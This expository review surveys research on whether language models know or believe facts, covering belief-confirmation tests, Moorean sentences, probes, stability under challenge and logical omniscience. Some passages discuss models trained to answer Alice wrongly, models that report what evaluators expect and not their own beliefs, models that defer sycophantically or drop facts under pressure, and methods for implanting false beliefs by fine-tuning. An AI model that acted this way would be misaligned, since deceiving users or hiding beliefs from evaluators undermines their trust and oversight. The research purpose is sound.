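When the journal version appeared, the management researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* that the models were giving "a premature fact check" instead of answering the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested that explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They replaced "believe" in KaBLE's question about the user's own belief with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident", and gave all 18 versions to ten models with publicly available weights from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

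The gap between accuracy on true and false claims depended heavily on the expression. It was 50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember", 49 for "I am certain" and 28 for "I believe". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did better when the claim was false. Fact-checking would explain the reversal, because a model that judges whether the user's opinion is correct will tend to answer yes when the user doubts a false claim.

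The user's stated confidence affected accuracy only at the top of the scale. The five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims when the user stated 0% to 80% confidence. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims barely changed.

Nguyen and Salim then had another model classify 9,000 of the written explanations. About 43% included a check of whether the claim was true. In one, a user supposed that a pope had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and the model being tested answered no because the rulers were Muslim. On false claims, explanations with such a check led to the correct answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This is only a correlation, so they also changed the instructions. The table gives average accuracy for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am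 certain".

| Instruction about fact-checking | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% |
| Required | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| Permitted | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Forbidden | 94.5% | 80.7% |

Forbidding fact-checking cut the gap from about 38 points to about 14. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, one of the worst models on false beliefs, rose from 33% to 96% with "believe". Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but often answer whether the claim is true instead.

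That weakens the "cannot" in the journal article's title more than the "reliably". Ordinary users do not add a sentence forbidding fact-checks, so Zou's practical worry about tutoring or medical advice still applies. The models in KaBLE usually answered correctly when the question was about James's belief. That question is as pointless as "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", so the errors on the first-person version probably don't arise only because a pointless question makes a listener look for another meaning. The models may treat users differently because they can correct a user but not James.

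The evidence for an underlying ability is also weaker than it looks, because "yes" is still the correct answer to every question. Nguyen and Salim got similar results when they changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for "yes". Perhaps the instruction made the models more likely to agree. Asking questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?", would help to settle this, and Nguyen and Salim suggest such questions for future work.

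They did include a check of this kind in another experiment, in which they reduced the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the claim was true, accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not just started saying yes to everything. But the other nine models showed little or no benefit.

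That experiment also provides baseline scores for both tasks on the same claims, half of them true and half false. Four of the models show every combination of good and bad:

| Model | Says correctly what the user believes | Says correctly whether the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 64.7% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 60.9% |

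Someone who used the first column to decide which model knew more facts would wrongly choose Gemma 3 4B over Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. Nguyen and Salim tested only small and mid-sized models, not the leading commercial ones, but one such pair is enough to show that a model can be better than another at one of the two abilities and worse at the other.

### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence has the form p ∧ ¬Bp, where Bp means that the speaker believes p. It can be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing so. But a speaker who obeys KD45 cannot believe the sentence, because that would require believing both p and ¬Bp. By positive introspection, believing p means also believing Bp, and consistency rules out believing both Bp and ¬Bp.

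Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moorean sentences, with and without a written chain of reasoning. Eleven of the models had public weights, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. For each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they wrote a Moorean sentence, a sensible one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these and asked whether it made sense.

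Overall, the models accepted the sensible sentence most often and the contradiction least, with the Moorean sentence in between, as people do. They had not just memorized the wording, because paraphrases were generally accepted no more often than the original. Their answers also depended on what Robin was doing. If a teacher had asked Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, "but I don't believe that" would be reasonable. In this setting, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without, while acceptance of the sensible sentence rose by only 6 and 15.

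Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about Robin. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and why she was speaking. For each situation, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. It separately rated how likely each situation was, given that she had said one of those sentences. A model that derived the second set of ratings from the first would consider only situations in which it had rated Robin likely to say that sentence.

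Most models did not answer consistently. In one situation, Robin has checked a skywalk and found it safe, but has a feeling that makes her believe it is unsafe. Most of the models expected her to say that it was not safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when told that she had said this, they judged the same situation to be a likely explanation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. When the models used reasoning, those in each family accepted as likely explanations between 27% and 58% of the situations in which they had ruled the sentence out.

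The models' written explanations suggest that they could also reach the answer by recalling philosophy they have learned. When the prompt gave no context, 70% of the explanations rejected the sentence by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of theirs. Zheng and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. If they do, the test partly measures whether a model knows a famous fact about philosophy, and a good score depends as much on that knowledge as on reasoning about belief.

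The test also concerns only Robin's beliefs. A model could judge all 200 sentences correctly and still state that the side gate is closed when the rest of its behaviour shows that it does not believe this.

### Puzzles with a possible-worlds solver

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested reasoning about knowledge with puzzles whose answers a program can compute. In one, ten gymnasts have finished a qualifying event. The coach gives each of them a sheet with everyone's result except their own, and announces that at least one reached the final. The coach then asks them all, over several rounds, whether they know their own result. Suppose your sheet shows one finalist, and she says in the first round of questions that she knows. If her sheet had shown another finalist, she could not have known her own result yet. So her sheet showed none, and you are not in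 the final.

The solver applies the possible-worlds rule directly. It lists every combination of results that fits the announcement. A gymnast knows her result if it is the same in all the remaining combinations that match her sheet. After each round, the solver removes the combinations in which a different set of gymnasts would have known their results, then repeats the check.

Gabay and colleagues wrote 1,400 puzzles, varying the story and who could see whom. Three of the stories were classics, including one about children with muddy foreheads that appears in many textbooks, and four were new, like the one about the gymnasts. In the symmetric puzzles, everyone sees everyone else, and a short formula gives the answer. In the asymmetric ones, each person sees a random selection of the others, and the solver has to eliminate possibilities step by step. Each puzzle stops at the round in which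 the model's character can first work out the answer, so the correct reply is always yes or no, although the model may also answer "I don't know".

The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the "yes" and "no" puzzles, so both missed and false answers of each kind lower them. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Classic, symmetric | New, symmetric | Classic, asymmetric | New, asymmetric |
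|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference to scores on the symmetric puzzles, so these models had not simply memorized the classic puzzles. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognize a familiar kind of problem and apply its usual solution, which doesn't work when the views are asymmetric. That is plausible, but asymmetric puzzles also take more steps and require the model to keep track of ten different views. Testing the models on puzzles of the same length about something other than knowledge would show how much of the drop in scores comes from reasoning about knowledge. The scores far below 0.5 probably include many replies of "I don't know".

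The table also leaves out five of the nine models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because they scored between 46% and 52% on the symmetric muddy-children puzzle, where guessing gives 50%. The prompt required the answer on the first line, before any explanation. Models that did not reason privately first therefore had to answer without working through the puzzle, which may explain some of these scores.

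In the asymmetric puzzles, the announcement was always that at least eight of the ten had the property, so only 56 combinations were possible at the start. A model that could run code could probably write its own solver, but Gabay and colleagues left testing models with tools to future work. Their solver shows that reasoning about knowledge is separate from knowing facts. It answers every puzzle correctly without storing any facts about capitals, whereas GPT-5 can name almost any capital but fails many of the puzzles.

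### How to sort a test

A reader can find out what a published test measures by replacing the claim in one of its questions with a claim of the opposite truth value and changing nothing else. The test measures reasoning about knowledge or belief if the correct answer stays the same, and knowledge of facts if it changes, because the model then needs to know whether the claim is true. Questions about the model itself, such as "Do you know who won the election?", need separate treatment because the correct answer depends on what that model knows.

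*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a character in a story will do, given what the character knows. Most models scored close to chance. For example, a character who has not heard that a shop is closed will still set off for it. The correct answer does not depend on whether any such shop is closed in the real world. The test therefore measures reasoning about knowledge, and the poor scores are not evidence that the models know few facts.

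KaBLE's question "I know that p. Is it true that p?" tests factual knowledge, although the word "know" makes it look like a test of reasoning about knowledge. The correct answer changes from yes to no when p changes from "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A model that accepted the user's statement and applied the truth axiom would answer yes both times, and KaBLE would mark the second answer wrong even though the inference was valid.

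## Testing whether the model believes p

Most definitions of knowledge require the model to believe p, so a tester who adopts one of them has to establish Bp. Whether p is true does not matter at this stage, so a good test should also detect false beliefs, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The weakest test is whether the model gives one correct answer, and the strongest is whether it has an internal state that represents p as true and affects what it does.

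### One correct completion

Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA's fill-in-the-blank sentences in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They checked how highly a model ranked the missing word among all the words in a fixed list, and assumed that models that ranked the right words highly had more factual knowledge.

A low rank is weak evidence that the model lacks the belief, since another wording might succeed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) therefore treats a LAMA score as a lower bound. Jiang and colleagues significantly raised the scores of early models just by trying a range of wordings.

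A high rank is weak evidence that the model believes p. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two altered versions of LAMA. One adds a negation to each sentence, and the other puts a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A model that completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly" has learned that "birds" and "fly" go together, not that birds can fly. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), the accuracy of Google's early model BERT fell steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements. BERT could also guess some answers from superficial clues in the wording. Current models are far more capable, but a single right answer could still be a guess.

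### Ranking rival answers

If belief means high confidence compared with the alternatives, a test of belief has to include those alternatives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a score that does this. For a given question, it pairs every correct answer, including different ways of writing the same answer, with every answer in a set of plausible wrong ones. The score is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the correct answer higher.

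Suppose a tester asks for the capital of Australia and lists three correct answers ("Canberra", "Canberra, ACT" and "the city of Canberra") and four wrong ones (Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth). Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. If "Canberra" ranks above all four wrong answers, "Canberra, ACT" above three and "the city of Canberra" above two, then the correct answer ranks higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, and the score is 9/12 = 0.75.

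A model that favours a wrong answer can get the same score. If the model ranks Sydney above all three correct answers, and ranks those above Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth, it again gets 9 of 12 pairs right. So a score below 1 does not settle whether the model believes p, and a tester should also report which answer the model ranked first.

To test whether models encode more facts than they express, Gekhman and colleagues ranked the same answers by four methods. Two used the model's probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. A third asked the model whether the answer was correct and took its probability of replying "True". These three methods use only output probabilities. The fourth used a probe, which they trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's activations.

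Researchers tested three small models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, the probe ranked answers better than the best of the other methods. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

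One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
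| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. In 9% of the study's questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Gekhman and colleagues describe such cases as perfect knowledge, but that is too strong if knowledge requires belief, because an answer can rank first without the model accepting it. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and gave "Volvo" only 8%.

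The gap also depends on which methods the probe is compared with. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two output-based methods in every setting, and a better question might narrow the gap further. The probe may also extract more information than the model uses. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

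### Agreement across paraphrases

Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages the score over all wordings of a question, but they used only one wording of each question to save computing time. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) used paraphrased fill-in-the-blank sentences to test directly whether models give the same answer to different wordings. All the models tested were inconsistent, though much more so for some kinds of fact than for others. Newer models do better. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which models answered reworded or translated questions fairly consistently on simple factual topics, but less consistently on controversial ones.

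A model's answers to different wordings can also agree because it tends to answer "yes", a habit that complicated the KaBLE results. The wordings should therefore include some whose correct answer is "no" and some that ask for a name.

A pass mark of 100% can also be too strict. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 20 wordings correctly, independently of the others. It will get all 20 right only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A tester who requires a perfect score will therefore usually conclude that the model lacks the belief, even though the errors may come from the random choice of tokens. Asking each wording several times would separate that randomness from a real dependence on wording.

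### Stability under challenge

A model may give the same answer however the question is worded, yet drop it as soon as a user objects. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, attribute this to how the belief relates to the model's other beliefs. If a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo would be easier to change than its belief about Paris.

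They used a probe to sort statements into those the model treats as true, false or neither, and counted the first group as beliefs. For each belief p, they took every other statement x that the model did not treat as false, and probed the sentence "Given x, p". The stability of p is the share of the statements x for which the probability that this sentence is true stays above a threshold. If there are 200 such statements and the probability stays above the threshold for 176, the stability of p is 0.88.

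Across 12 models, median stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for which conditions a drug treats. The probability of p on its own explained less than half of the variation. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

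That result suggests the measure captures something real, but the threshold is low. Dies and colleagues set it at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements they had already counted as beliefs. With three categories, that can be as low as one third. A belief could therefore count as stable even if the model gave it a probability below one half, and few people would call that believing it.

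Sokol and colleagues asked whether models have core beliefs. So much else depends on a core belief that it should survive an argument the model cannot answer. They chose five candidates: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each model faced the same 20 challenges in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated each conversation five times. Some challenges appealed to friendship and others argued that a language model cannot really know anything, but none offered evidence against the fact.

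Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it asserted the falsehood or openly suspended judgment. Each model did so in at least one conversation. The 2025 models typically took 3 to 8 turns. One model, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2, declared the Earth flat after a user asked it to "be vulnerable". The newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, held out longer and resisted appeals to friendship better, but they still gave way after conceding that their confidence only reflected their training data.

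The study counted a model as failing on a fact if it gave way even once in any of the five runs. A model had 100 turns per fact, so if it had an independent 1% chance of giving way at each turn, it would fail 63% of the time. Real turns are not independent, but the calculation shows how strict the criterion is. Some models that gave way returned to the truth later in the same conversation. The study did not compare these facts with trivial ones, so core facts may still have more protection than others. It also did not test people in the same conversations.

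### Saying something without believing it

When DeepSeek's model wrote that the Earth was flat, it may have been playing along without believing it. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem for researchers who want examples of models lying. Researchers often place the model in a story that encourages deception, but then it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just following an instruction to play a part. Other false answers may be closer to reflexes. For example, the paper mentions a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. That model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

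A model may also assert p out of deference to the user. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. A model may therefore agree with a user that p is true while everything else it does depends on p being false.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. If a prompt contains a convincing but fake news report that Spain has moved its capital to Barcelona, a model that answers "Barcelona" may be honest, even though it would say "Madrid" without the report. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake such an answer for a lie.

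A tester can separate these explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time. If a model tells a flat-Earth enthusiast that the Earth is flat, the tester can ask it in the same conversation for the shortest flight route from Santiago to Sydney. If the model assumes a round Earth without saying so, it was probably deferring to the user. This test gives good evidence but is not conclusive, because a model that is thoroughly playing a role would plan the route as if the Earth were flat.

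Economists can also pay people for accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a scheme in which someone announces a probability x for a statement and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. People maximize their expected payment by announcing the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who thinks the statement is 70% likely to be true expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents from announcing 1. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it, but developers already reward models during training and could try to use a similar scheme to train them to report honestly.

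### Why rewarding answers cannot guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one natural version of this plan is not guaranteed to succeed. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects and extra nodes for the model's answers and the reward it receives. A second such diagram represents the model's beliefs. The two diagrams may differ in which variables cause which and in how probable each value is.

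In their example, a model reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. An answer is truthful if it matches the real weather, which the first diagram represents. It is honest if it is the most probable value in the second diagram, given the report. Even a careful agent can give an honest answer that isn't truthful. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally make an honest call that is false.

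A model can be honest in this sense without believing its answer. Suppose it gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.35 and fog 0.25. "Sunny" is then its honest answer, even though it gives a probability of 0.6 that the sun wasn't shining. So an honest answer that p establishes Bp only if the tester also knows that the model's confidence is high.

The proof assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the model makes no mistakes about what it directly observes. It also assumes that the model is capable enough to choose the best-rewarded way of answering in every training situation, and that the developers, or whatever system evaluates the answers, can reward only what looks right to them. Finally, it assumes that the training method does not favor any of the models that do equally well in training over the others.

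Suppose a company trains a model to say whether pieces of code work, and an engineer checks its answers.

1. The engineer judges every piece of code in training correctly.
2. One possible model reports whether it thinks the code works. Another reports what the engineer would conclude. In training they give the same answers and earn the same reward.
3. Because the training method is indifferent between them, it may produce either one.
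4. The company then uses the model on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The first model reports the bug. The second says that the code works, although its own beliefs imply that it doesn't.

Even perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a model gets more reward by copying them, and every sufficiently capable model ends up dishonest.

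Friedl and colleagues prove only that training may produce the second model, and they don't estimate how likely this is. Real training methods may well favour one of the two models, for example because it is simpler. The theorem also doesn't cover developers who reward a model for its internal states as well as its answers. But the same reasoning applies to tests. If testers ask only questions they can check, a model that reports its beliefs and a model that predicts the testers' verdict will both pass. This matters a great deal for questions that only the model can answer, but hardly at all for Canberra, since a model that expects the tester to accept "Canberra" very probably believes that answer too.

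### Four standards for an internal belief

Researchers who have a model's weights can read and change every activation in it, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a state that marks statements as true or false. They propose four standards for calling such a state a belief, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

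The first is accuracy. Readings of the state should be mostly right for settled facts that the model has had every chance to learn, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. The model can still have false beliefs on other matters. But many other properties coincide with truth on a list of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on statements without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned a property that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

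Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same reading for a paraphrase. A tester can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not treat "it is even" and "it is odd" as both true. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because readings that track what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as readings that track the truth.

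Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. One reason to require it is that a probe that works only on cities can't show what a model believes about medicine. A direction for truth is a pattern of activations along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that positive and negative sentences about cities seemed to have different directions for truth, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

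The last standard is use, which requires the state to influence the model's output in the way a belief would. Even an accurate probe can't establish this by reading activations, so the tester has to intervene. Suppose a user doesn't want to get wet and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The tester changes the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. This is a better test than asking "True or false?", because the intervention might only have made the model more likely to output the word "false".

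Tests of whether models use the truth information in their activations have had mixed results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) detected failures on medical questions from the activations of two small models, but could not correct them by adding a fixed pattern to the activations (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions best for reading truthfulness often differ from those best for changing answers. So a failure to change the answers doesn't prove that the model has no usable representation of truth, because the tester may have steered in the wrong direction.

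*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four standards and got more encouraging results. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. The results were best for individual attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism.

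Even a state that meets the standards on ordinary questions may not mean the same thing throughout a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Google's Gemma a prewritten role-play in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Readings for general questions stayed about the same, but for questions about the subject of the conversation, false answers came to look more factual than true ones. The model's beliefs may have changed, or the state may have been tracking what is true in the current text all along, which matches reality in most conversations but not in a role-play.

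### Implanting a false belief

Another way to check a test is to try to create a belief and see whether the test detects it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared persuasive prompting, editing the weights that store particular facts, and synthetic document fine-tuning. This last method continued the model's training on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that assumed the claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

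They used three tests to measure how deeply the model held each belief. First, they checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks. For instance, a model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F should write that temperature into the program for a smart oven. Second, they checked whether the model kept to the claim when told to reason from first principles, or when another model argued against the claim over four turns. Third, they checked whether probes classified the claim as true.

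Editing the weights worked poorly. Prompting did well in related tasks, and probes usually classified the prompted claims as true, but the model tended to abandon them under pressure. A tester using only the probe would have counted these claims as beliefs. Fine-tuning on documents passed all three tests for most claims, but not for obvious falsehoods. For example, the model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a separate test on another model, longer reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs implanted by fine-tuning.

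Slocum and colleagues seem too quick to conclude that a prompted model does not genuinely believe the claim. Someone who accepts a claim on the word of one source may believe it and still give it up after hearing a good argument. Resistance to argument shows that a belief is deep, but someone can hold a shallow belief without it.

They also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects before testing it on the remaining one. The probe picked out most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones. They warn that a detectable difference does not imply that the model disbelieves a claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this.

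In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tags or the prompt. On simple questions about claims the model had never seen, the share of such responses rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These beliefs held up less well under pressure than beliefs produced by training on one claim.

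The original model often went along with the claims but named their source, which the researchers scored as a failure. People who say "according to the newspaper" usually believe what they are reporting, so the low starting rate doesn't mean that the model rejected the claims. The researchers also trained a version of the model with rewards for acting on the claim without naming its source. This raised the rate further, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it also made the rate a less trustworthy measure, since the model may only have learned to hide the source.

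So they looked for evidence that they had not trained the model to produce. They translated activations in the middle layers into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These came up often when the original model read a false claim, but rarely when the trained models did. That makes hidden disbelief less likely, though the word count could miss some forms of it.

### The case that models have no beliefs

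Some researchers think language models have no beliefs for any of these tests to find. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". A model's humanlike writing is weak evidence against him, since a model trained to imitate people will sound as if it has beliefs whether or not it does.

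Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes rather than for believing truths, but tracking the truth about food and predators helped them pass on their genes. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. They are right that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, but their reply shows only that models could have beliefs. They accept this, and say that if no internal state comes close to meeting their standards for belief, describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

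The word "belief" may also be too flexible. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. If a model says that the Earth is flat but plans a flight route that assumes it is round, someone could always invent beliefs that explain both. The paper concludes that attributing beliefs to a model is useful only when they are compared with what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. Models, like people, will fall short of that standard, but a tester can measure by how much.

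Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief is an internal representation or a pattern of behaviour. If it is a pattern of behaviour, consistent answers that survive rewording and challenge could be enough for belief, and failing to find an internal state would not matter much. A tester can avoid depending on either view by reporting the test results directly, for example that the model named Canberra in 19 of 20 wordings and kept that answer through ten challenges.

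## Testing whether the model believes what follows from p

If a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that Australia has only one capital, it ought to believe that Sydney is not the capital. A model that gets this wrong may have learned little more than a sentence about Canberra. Testers therefore check the consequences of p as well as p itself. Standard epistemic logic requires the model to believe all of these consequences, but testers have to decide which ones to require.

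### Why every model fails the strictest test

That requirement comes from the closure axiom, K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq), and the rule that the agent knows every logical truth. Together they imply that if q follows logically from p and r, and the agent knows p and r, then the agent also knows q.

1. p → (r → q) is a logical truth, because q follows from p and r.
2. K(p → (r → q)). (From 1, by the rule)
3. K(r → q). (From 2 and Kp, by closure)
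4. Kq. (From 3 and Kr, by closure)

The same steps prove logical omniscience for any number of premises, and for belief as well as knowledge, since KD45 includes both principles.

No real system could meet this standard. Every statement has infinitely many consequences, so a program would have to work them out on request, and it can't always do so. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (which covers words such as "all" and "some"), whether the conclusion follows. Programs can decide this for the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", but a full table of possibilities for 100 statements has about 10^30 rows, and even clever programs take too long on some cases. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give an example of people falling short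 of the standard. Until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, mathematicians only suspected that Fermat's last theorem was true, although they had long accepted the axioms it follows from.

Since every model fails a test of omniscience, failing it reveals nothing about any particular model. A tester has to choose something weaker.

### Weaker standards

In 1984 Hector Levesque separated explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. His logic replaces possible worlds with situations, which can support both a statement and its negation, or neither. A situation that supports both p and ¬p also supports p → q, because ¬p is enough to make the conditional true, but it need not support q. An agent can therefore explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q. A tester would first establish some of the model's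 explicit beliefs, then use a theorem prover to derive consequences from them, and count how many of these the model also believes explicitly. If the explicit beliefs contradict one another, everything follows from them, so the tester would have to pick out a consistent subset.

Awareness logic, which Fagin and Halpern introduced in 1988, adds a condition to the possible-worlds rule. The agent knows q only if q is true in every accessible world and the agent is aware of q. Suppose a chatbot has read that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and it correctly says that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin whenever someone asks. It might still suggest amoxicillin for an infection if nothing in the conversation brought up the connection. Asking "Is amoxicillin safe for this patient?" brings it up, and so can create the awareness the tester wanted to measure. A better test compares the model's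 answers to direct questions with its behavior on tasks in which q matters but nobody mentions it.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed in 1994 that an agent knows q if its algorithm answers "Yes" when given q. The algorithm can also answer "No" or "?". It is sound if it answers "Yes" only when q is true in every accessible world, and "No" only when q is false in at least one. Algorithmic knowledge, as this is called, suits language models well because the algorithm could be a model with a fixed prompt, greedy decoding and a limit of 2,000 tokens. A tester would count "Yes" answers separately for statements that follow from p and statements that don't.

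Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, show that without added constraints, both awareness logic and algorithmic knowledge allow an agent to know exactly the sentences on any finite list and nothing else. None of the usual axioms for K holds, not even the truth axiom. So a tester who adopts awareness logic has to specify what the model is aware of before deriving any predictions from it. For example, if the model is aware of every statement in a certain vocabulary, closure holds within that vocabulary, because a model that is aware of p → q is then also aware of q.

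A tester can also limit the requirement to relevant consequences of p. If p is "This patient is allergic to penicillin" and the model is a chatbot that advises nurses, "This patient should not take amoxicillin" is relevant, but "This patient is allergic to penicillin or Paris is in Spain" is not. The tester would measure the model's accuracy on a list of relevant consequences.

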